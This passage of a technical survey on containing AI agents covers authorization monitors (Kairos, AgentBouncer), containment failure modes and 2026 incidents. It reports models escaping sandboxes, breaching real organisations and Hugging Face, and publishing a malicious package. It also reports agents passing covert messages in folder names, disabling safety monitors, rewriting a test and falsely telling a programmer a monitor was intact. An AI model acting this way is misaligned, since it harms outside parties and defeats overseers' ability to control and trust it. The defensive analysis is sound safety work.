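They found the same trade-off with existing products. With OpenShell set to deny all network access, the agent did no harm in 12 attack runs but completed only two of four harmless ones. When they added SafeAgents, which scans proposed tool calls, and their own mediator, the agent completed all four harmless runs but leaked an encoded secret in two of the seven attack runs they could score. They could not score the other five because the model SafeAgents used as a judge ran out of output tokens before giving a verdict.

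Singh and Srinivasa then had the mediator check the message against a fixed text. The strictest version refused both attacks but also both harmless uploads, because the agent had typed the characters `\n` where the rule required an actual line break. After each refusal, the agent told its user that it had published the report. A second version, which accepted several ways of formatting the same text, refused both attacks and allowed both harmless uploads.

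This worked because the permitted text was known in advance. A sales report has new figures every quarter, but it can keep the same structure. The company could therefore let the assistant submit only a table of regional totals and have a trusted program write the email around it.

The study used one small local model and tasks its authors wrote, and it ran each task twice per arrangement. It is good evidence that combining controls can reopen a route that one of them had closed, but weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere.

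### Context from the SDK

The mediator failed because it treated the guard's approval as sufficient. An SDK-level check, like a model-based monitor, is safer if it can add restrictions but never remove them. The containment layer might allow the sales assistant to email only employees and existing customers. The SDK-level check, which has access to the conversation and a record of what the assistant has read, could then refuse an email to a customer if it contained someone else's data.

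ActPlane applies the same principle to the rules that agents add for themselves. A checker in the kernel rejects any addition that would weaken a rule the agent inherited.

Under this arrangement, the SDK is not part of the trusted base for the outer limits. If a malicious package disables the SDK-level check, the assistant can still email only employees and customers. But the company has to trust the SDK for finer decisions, so the package could send one customer's data to another. If the outer layer instead opens a route whenever the SDK requests one, all the code in the agent's program becomes part of the trusted base for that route.

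### Holding an effect until its purpose is clearer

Kairos tries to improve authorization by delaying decisions. Its monitor can release an action, refuse it or hold it while the agent carries on. In the paper's example, a web page tells a coding agent to install a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs before each commit. Many projects use such hooks, so installing one is not a good reason for refusal, but this instruction came from an untrusted source. The monitor therefore holds the change in a temporary copy of the project. When the agent next commits, the hook runs and tries to send a private key to an outside address. The monitor refuses the request, and the attempt is evidence for discarding the hook.

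The monitor follows three steps for each action:

1. If one of the operator's rules forbids the action, the monitor refuses it.
2. If the values that direct the action, such as a recipient's address, come from a trusted source, and the destination may receive the data, the monitor releases the action.
3. Otherwise, the monitor asks an "oracle", which can be a person or a language model, to compare the action with the user's task.

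The monitor can hold file changes, and it can hold web requests if the agent does not need the content of the reply. For those requests, it gives the agent a stand-in reply and sends the real request later. If the agent needs the content, the oracle has to decide immediately.

The monitor would refer Tuesday's email to the oracle because the stranger's address came from the PDF, not from the user. It would also refer the email if the message contained customer data that the recipient was not cleared to receive. But Kairos finds sensitive data by matching text, so it could miss customer names that the agent had encoded. The paper excludes deliberate encoding from its claims about authorization.

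On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and oracle, Kairos reduced the success rate of attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 82.7% without protection. When the monitor refused every action that would have gone to the oracle, attacks succeeded about as rarely, but the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks. In this test, the fixed policy provided nearly all the security, and the oracle allowed legitimate actions that would otherwise have been refused.

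Kairos performed worse on harder tests. In one, an attacker's model rewrote each injection over six rounds, and 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without protection. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own. On open-ended tasks, Kairos cut successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the agent completed 37.1% of tasks while under attack, compared with 55.5% without protection. Much of this drop occurred because later steps depended on an action the monitor was still holding.

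None of these tests measured Kairos at the boundary where it would normally run. The benchmarks simulate their tools, so the researchers used an adapter to pass each tool call to the monitor with its name and arguments intact. In a real deployment, the monitor would receive only file operations and web requests. According to the paper, a policy written for those can express fewer rules, which would leave more decisions to the oracle. The paper also notes that no existing benchmark builds an attack from individually legitimate steps, such as reading the customer table and sending an email. The results are good evidence for the way Kairos makes decisions, but do not show how well it handles the semantic gap.

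### Letting a model judge system calls

Joos and Pradel (2026) tested their system, AgentBouncer, on real system calls. It intercepts the calls that a coding agent's tools make and can block any of them before it takes effect. A list of 60 patterns allows routine operations, such as reading system libraries, and a language model called the arbiter judges the rest. The arbiter receives the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for it, and decides whether the operation is safe and whether the task needs it. The less necessary an operation seems, the more confident the arbiter must be that it is safe.

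In one attack, the agent has a tool that checks whether a code patch is valid but also deletes a system file that stores group passwords. An SDK-level check would receive an ordinary call to the tool. AgentBouncer intercepts the deletion itself, and the arbiter refuses it because checking a patch does not require it. The rest of the tool's work goes ahead.

A proxy gives the arbiter the address and content of web requests, which narrows the semantic gap for leaks. When malicious code tried to read a configuration file and send it to an outside server, the arbiter usually allowed the read because it was harmless by itself, but refused every attempt to send the contents.

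Joos and Pradel combined 340 attacks with real programming tasks. AgentBouncer reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 99.4% to 10.6%. When there was no attack, the agent solved about as many tasks with AgentBouncer (72.9%) as without it (71.5%). An average run involved about 28,000 decisions, but the arbiter made fewer than eight of them because the list and stored decisions covered the rest. AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent to each task.

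Most of the 36 successful attacks consisted of steps that were not clearly harmful, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. The arbiter also does not receive what a program writes to a file, so it sometimes allowed malicious additions to the script that runs when a user opens a shell. Attacks that placed text in the user's task succeeded about twice as often as the others (14.1% against 7.1%). The arbiter also receives that text, though Joos and Pradel say most of these successes were not clearly harmful. The attacks were a fixed set, so the results do not show how AgentBouncer would perform against someone trying to mislead the arbiter.

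When Joos and Pradel removed the arbiter and refused everything outside the list, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.2% of its tasks. The list was deliberately general, and a company with a narrow, predictable task could write a better one. But in open-ended programming, fixed restrictions tight enough to stop these attacks also stopped much of the legitimate work, which agrees with the results from Kairos and from Singh and Srinivasa's sandbox.

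### What the operator then has to trust

Kairos can guarantee confinement only if the host machine, isolation layer and monitor work correctly. In the prototype, the monitor includes a proxy that decrypts web traffic and a program that handles the agent's file operations. The paper leaves the oracle out of the trusted base because a mistaken oracle cannot let the agent bypass the monitor. But the operator still depends on the oracle to prevent harm done through permitted actions, because it can let through a leak that the policy had held.

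AgentBouncer depends on the kernel, the installed system tools, the model provider and the harness being trustworthy. It runs the agent's tools in a separate container, so a malicious tool cannot easily alter AgentBouncer. But it relies on the harness to report each tool call and the reason for it, and its threat model assumes that nobody has tampered with the harness. It would protect a company from a poisoned tool, but not from a compromised copy of LiteLLM that the harness had loaded.

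| | Added to the trusted base | What a misled model could do |
|---|---|---|
| SDK that can only add restrictions | Nothing for the outer limits | Use any permission that the outer limits allow |
| Kairos | The monitor and its isolation layer, plus the oracle for actions the monitor refers to it | Release an action that the monitor had held |
| AgentBouncer | The program that intercepts calls, its proxy, the harness and the arbiter | Allow an operation that the fixed list does not cover |

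In both Kairos and AgentBouncer, an operator can write fixed rules that block certain actions, and the model cannot override them. The tests of both systems included no such rules, because rules written against known attacks would have inflated the results. A company that knows which actions it would never accept has no such reason to leave them out.

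## How the containment layer itself can fail

Kairos, AgentBouncer and Airlock all depend on a boundary that works as the operator believes it does. In several incidents in 2026, agents reached systems that their operators thought were out of reach. A containment layer can fail like this in four ways:

- **Missing boundary.** The operator believes a limit is in place, but nobody set it up, or someone set it up wrongly.
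- **Inherited reach.** The limit works, but a permitted service can reach places the agent can't, and the agent gets the service to act for it.
- **Flawed enforcement.** The software that enforces the limit has a bug.
- **Covert channel.** The agent passes information through something that nobody meant for communication, so no rule applies to it.

One incident can involve several of these failures, but each needs its own remedy, because patching the firewall doesn't protect an operator who never turned it on.

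### Evaluations with live internet access

In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs for signs that its models had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside testing company that supplied the environment.

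The models got out without having to defeat any barrier. In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company behind it. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one, and stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

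Telling the models in the prompt that they were offline probably made things worse, because they then mostly assumed that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated.

Other developers had the same kind of problem. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website during one of Irregular's tests, which should have been offline. In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, Raftari (2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three organisations' systems during an Irregular evaluation in May, but cautions that this incident may have had a different technical cause. Even so, three developers had relied on the same supplier, Irregular, to set the containment boundary correctly.

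A missing boundary is usually easy to detect. Before each run, a small program inside the sandbox can try to contact outside addresses, and the run starts only if every attempt fails. Anthropic lists checking all internet routes among the measures that could have prevented its incidents.

Searching old records is a poorer substitute, partly because the search can also have gaps. According to Raftari, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first review had missed the incident because some sessions were left out.

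### Counting the paths through a boundary

A containment layer can also miss a few paths while covering the rest. An operator can find these gaps only by listing the paths an agent might take and testing whether the layer checks each one.

*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) evaluates a tool-call gateway built into the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. The first version of the paper claimed that the gateway mediated all 123 paths. For the July 2026 revision, Son rebuilt the test, found that the gateway mediated 43 of 59 paths, and withdrew the earlier claim.

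| Type of path | Paths listed | Checked by the gateway | Unchecked, but reach nothing protected | Unchecked, and reach a resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions offered to agents in a WebAssembly sandbox | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls from ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The overall figure of 73% understates the gateway's coverage, because ten of the 16 unchecked paths reach nothing that needs protection. Without those ten, the gateway checks 43 of 49 paths, or 88%. An attacker can choose an unchecked path every time, so neither percentage is the chance of stopping an attack. The six remaining unchecked paths include calls that fetch data, store it and send messages, which might be all an attacker needs to steal data.

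Son still claims complete mediation for agents that stay inside the WebAssembly sandbox, because they can't make those six calls. The claim depends on the compiler that turns WebAssembly into machine code, and Son notes that earlier versions had bugs that could break the isolation.

A list of paths also covers only those somebody thought of. Son's count leaves out kernel flaws and hidden channels such as timing, and the total fell from 123 to 59 between versions, so what counts as a path is partly a matter of judgement. Such a list is still much more useful to an operator than a bare claim of complete mediation. For the sales assistant, it would include the database, the mail service, the connection to the model provider, and easily forgotten routes such as DNS lookups, log uploads and software updates.

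### The reach of a permitted service

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet. They needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use its own installation of JFrog's Artifactory, a package service that could connect to the internet to fetch packages.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents reached the public internet by exploiting flaws in Artifactory. They were looking for solutions to their test and reasoned that Hugging Face might have them. They used credentials that other people had left exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of its production server workers.

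On 9 July one agent gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls still blocked the connection. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory, the one exception to the rule against direct connections.

This was also a software failure, since the agents needed a flaw in Artifactory. But the flaw opened a route to the internet only because Artifactory had an outside connection.

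An agent can reach every destination on its allowlist and every destination those services can be made to contact, so even a single entry can give it access to the whole internet. The sales assistant's allowlist contains only the database and the mail service, but some databases can load data from a web address and some mail services fetch link previews. The company would have to turn these features off or also put egress limits on the two services.

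An agent can also reach outside its sandbox through the files it is allowed to write. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of an agent that can write only in its project folder. The folder contains a code-formatting tool that the user's editor runs on every save. If the agent alters that tool, the editor will run the altered version outside the sandbox. By default, Codex makes a few sensitive folders read-only, including the one for Git hooks, but it can't protect every file that an outside program might later run.

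OpenAI's first repair addressed the known flaw but did not block all outbound access. After the agents overloaded Artifactory on 4 July, OpenAI took the damaged installation offline, removed a credential that many agents had shared, and blocked the vulnerable functions. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI attributes the July escape to a separate, previously unknown flaw. It blocked all outbound access on 20 July and later removed Artifactory from that environment.

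A less drastic design would copy the necessary packages into a store that is read-only for agents and has no outside connection. Someone would have to choose the packages in advance, which is easy for an agent with a fixed job but hard for one doing open-ended research.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their 91-page analysis covers only 7 to 13 July and concentrates on how the agents worked together. The account of the earlier warnings and of what happened inside OpenAI on 19 July therefore comes largely from OpenAI itself. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the Harvard computer scientist James Mickens says the first public accounts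 from OpenAI and Anthropic are plausible, but the public has too little detail to verify them.

### Flaws in the enforcing software

In October 2026 the security startup AIR announced a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product for running code in isolation. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) traces the flaw to the product's network filter. An agent could exploit the way servers check digital certificates to make an approved server pass data to an unapproved one. The sandbox would never contact the unapproved server directly, so its own traffic would look normal.

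The approved server carries the data, as Artifactory did, so this case also involves inherited reach. AIR places the fault in Vercel's filter, and Vercel told AIR that it needed time to develop a patch. AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw but could not rule it out. AIR sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in the finding. Vercel had not commented publicly when Smalley wrote.

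While a vendor works on a patch, its customers can limit what the flaw exposes by shortening their allowlists and keeping real credentials outside the sandbox.

The OpenAI incident includes a plainer example of flawed enforcement. On 19 July, agents used a flaw in the Linux kernel to break out of a container and take over the host machine. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, points out that the flaw had been public for weeks and that OpenAI had not patched it when it rebuilt the system earlier in the month. Patching it promptly would have closed that route, but would not have helped with the flaws in Artifactory, which had no patch because nobody had reported them.

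### Messages in folder names

A program might use a shared disk as a covert channel by filling it to send a 1 and emptying it to send a 0. Any other program that can check the free space could read the message. Programs can also communicate through timing if one can measure how long another delays a shared resource.

Each of the sandboxes for OpenAI's agents had limits on what it could reach, but all of them could reach the same Artifactory store, which OpenAI had provided for downloading software. In May, the agents began leaving notes for one another there as files. After OpenAI tightened the rules in July, they put the messages in folder names. Agents that were supposed to work separately used the notes to share tools, stolen credentials and instructions.

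If the receiver of a covert message can distinguish *N* equally likely signals, each signal carries log₂ *N* bits. Suppose the sales assistant may look up any of 1,024 products on a supplier's website, and an attacker can read the website's logs. Each lookup can then carry log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so the assistant could send a 256-bit encryption key in 26 lookups. A 50-megabyte customer table, which is 400 million bits, would need 40 million lookups, or about 463 days at one per second.

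Limits on the number of requests protect large tables much better than keys and passwords. An operator can also slow a covert channel by adding random delays or making all messages the same size, because the sender then has to repeat data to get through the noise. These measures also slow legitimate work.

Airlock removes many possible channels because the agent does not share a kernel with the supervisor or the host. Programs that share a kernel also share process lists, file caches and other records that can carry signals.

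Airlock's two virtual machines still share a physical computer, so activity in one can affect the speed of the other. Approved services can also observe the order, size and timing of the agent's requests. Removing these channels would mean giving the agent its own hardware and no access to outside services, which would leave it able to do very little. Airlock's guarantees exclude timing channels for this reason, and Son also excludes them from Governed MCP.

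### Poor configuration or capable agents

Security specialists disagree about what the incidents of 2026 mean for sandboxes in general. Some blame poor configuration, which operators know how to fix. Others think agents are now good enough at hacking to make any software boundary doubtful.

The chief executive of Coder takes the first view in the TechRadar column discussed earlier, arguing that the OpenAI incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. Coder makes software for running development environments, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security at Meta and has since co-founded a security company, broadly agrees. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* he says the industry knew such an incident could happen and failed to take basic precautions.

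Schneier (2026), a well-known security writer, takes the second view in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*. He writes "It won't work" and then quotes someone who had tested the model GPT 5.6-Cyber against an ordinary virtual machine. The model succeeded often enough to convince the tester that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain an agent with strong hacking skills. Too much of the machine's software is open to attack, and even a feature as harmless as a display gives the agent more to attack.

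Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, presents himself as weighing other people's arguments, and his account of the OpenAI case contains evidence for both sides. The agents chained previously unknown flaws in the only route they were allowed to use, which suggests unusual skill. But an OpenAI team had noticed the agents' message board in late May and done nothing, and the company acted only when the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory.

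Most known cases support the view that containment fails because of configuration errors. The Anthropic incidents, OpenAI's test with Irregular and apparently the Gemini case all began with an internet connection that should not have existed. Another OpenAI case, in September, began the same way when a model in training exploited a mistake in the DNS settings.

The Hugging Face incident is harder to explain this way. Between 26 June and 9 July, OpenAI's agents exploited at least three previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, and no setting would have removed them. OpenAI did not have to give a hacking test a package service connected to the internet, but agents usually need some outside service, and the software behind any such service may have flaws.

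Both views can be right about the same incident. Configuration largely determines how many flaws an agent has to find before it gets out, and the agent's skill determines how quickly it finds them. In July one weak service was enough, because no other control separated Artifactory from the internet. If a separate control had covered Artifactory's own connections, the agents would have had to defeat that too. Skilled agents also make configuration more important, because they are more likely to find any mistake. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping and independent controls for each security goal, on the assumption that an agent may defeat any one of them.

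The incidents are weaker evidence of how often an ordinary agent would attack its sandbox, because OpenAI and Anthropic were testing hacking skills and had switched off their products' normal safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with the standard ChatGPT harness and system prompt, it found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. An operator of the sales assistant should probably worry first about a missing or incomplete boundary, but one whose agent can write exploits has to plan for any single layer to fail.

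In a passage that Willison quotes, Green observes that OpenAI's separately sandboxed agents changed one another's behaviour by leaving instructions in a shared package cache. He worries that if personal assistants can do the same through email or shared documents, an injected instruction could spread from one to the next like a worm. A stronger sandbox around each assistant would not prevent this, because an email assistant has to read email.

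### What testing can find

Each of the four failures needs a different kind of test.

| Failure | Useful test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Missing boundary | Try to connect to the outside from inside the sandbox | Routes the test does not try, and later changes to the settings |
| Inherited reach | List everything that each permitted service can contact | Connections that exist only when someone exploits a flaw |
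| Flawed enforcement | Have skilled people or agents attack the sandbox | Flaws that the testers do not find |
| Covert channel | List what the agent shares with others, and measure how fast data can pass through it | Shared resources that nobody listed |

Testing the boundary before a run is not enough, because settings change. Raftari argues that operators have to verify it while the agent is working. OpenAI recommends continuously using AI agents to attack one's own environment, since several harmless-looking changes can combine to open a gap. The testing agents should be at least as skilled as the agent in the sandbox, or their failure to escape is only weak evidence that the sandbox is secure.

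Operators should also test what happens when part of the containment layer breaks. Kovacs reported in November 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had looked for other routes to the internet after its sandbox's proxy failed (*OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*). A proxy failure should leave the agent with no connection at all.

Operators can also reduce the chance that an agent will test the boundary. OpenAI's agents received some impossible tasks and kept searching for a way to complete them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed up on the company's own incidents in August. According to Raftari, the changes it announced included checks that a task can be solved, clear instructions about which systems are in scope, and stronger isolation for high-risk sandboxes.

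### Monitoring and its blind spots

Monitoring can catch a failure that no test predicted, but it helps only if someone acts on the alert. On 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected agents scanning the internal network. The staff on call traced the activity to the hacking test and said there was no need to stop it. The alert that led OpenAI to discover the Hugging Face attack came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

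OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes check for suspicious patterns inside the model, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents read the full record and decide whether to involve a person. The monitoring covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and its staff's use of Codex.

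When OpenAI replayed the July records through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying that incident, so agents that behave differently might be harder to detect.

An agent may also be able to interfere with its monitor. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two October cases from ordinary coding work at OpenAI. On 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol, which had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not.

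Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) adds that the second agent's helper had rewritten a test to confirm that the monitor was absent. OpenAI detected both cases on the day they happened. Neither reached the severity level that stops an agent automatically.

OpenAI has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring. In either case, the operator's problem is that the monitors depended on settings and code the agents could edit, much as an SDK-level check depends on the program it runs in. OpenAI has changed the automatic reviewer required for all internal Codex work so that it stops actions that would disable monitoring. It is also building a system to end any job that lacks the required monitoring. Keeping the monitors' settings where agents cannot edit them would protect those settings even if the reviewer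 made a mistake.

### Stopping an agent that has got out

A containment layer can detect an escape without stopping it promptly. In the September DNS case, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Yet *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent ran for two and a half hours. If both times are measured from when the agent reached the internet, more than two hours passed between the start of the review and the shutdown. OpenAI then paused training for a second time. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the improvements OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

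An automatic cut-off would be faster. A controller outside the sandbox could close the agent's network connection as soon as a serious alert arrived, and a person could decide later whether to restore it. But false alarms would interrupt legitimate work. The harm would depend on the monitor's accuracy and on the work interrupted. Pausing the sales assistant for ten minutes does little harm, but stopping a large training run does much more, so the operator has a reason to wait for a person's judgement before stopping one.

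Even an immediate shutdown cannot reverse what the agent has already done. The package that Mythos 5 published could keep running on other people's computers even if the run that created it was stopped. At OpenAI, agents from a different model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them on 19 July to regain administrator access. To clean up the next day, OpenAI had to shut down six pods (groups of containers) that agents had created, disable 311 repositories and delete 22 administrator accounts. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but it then found one more copy running and shut it down on 29 July.
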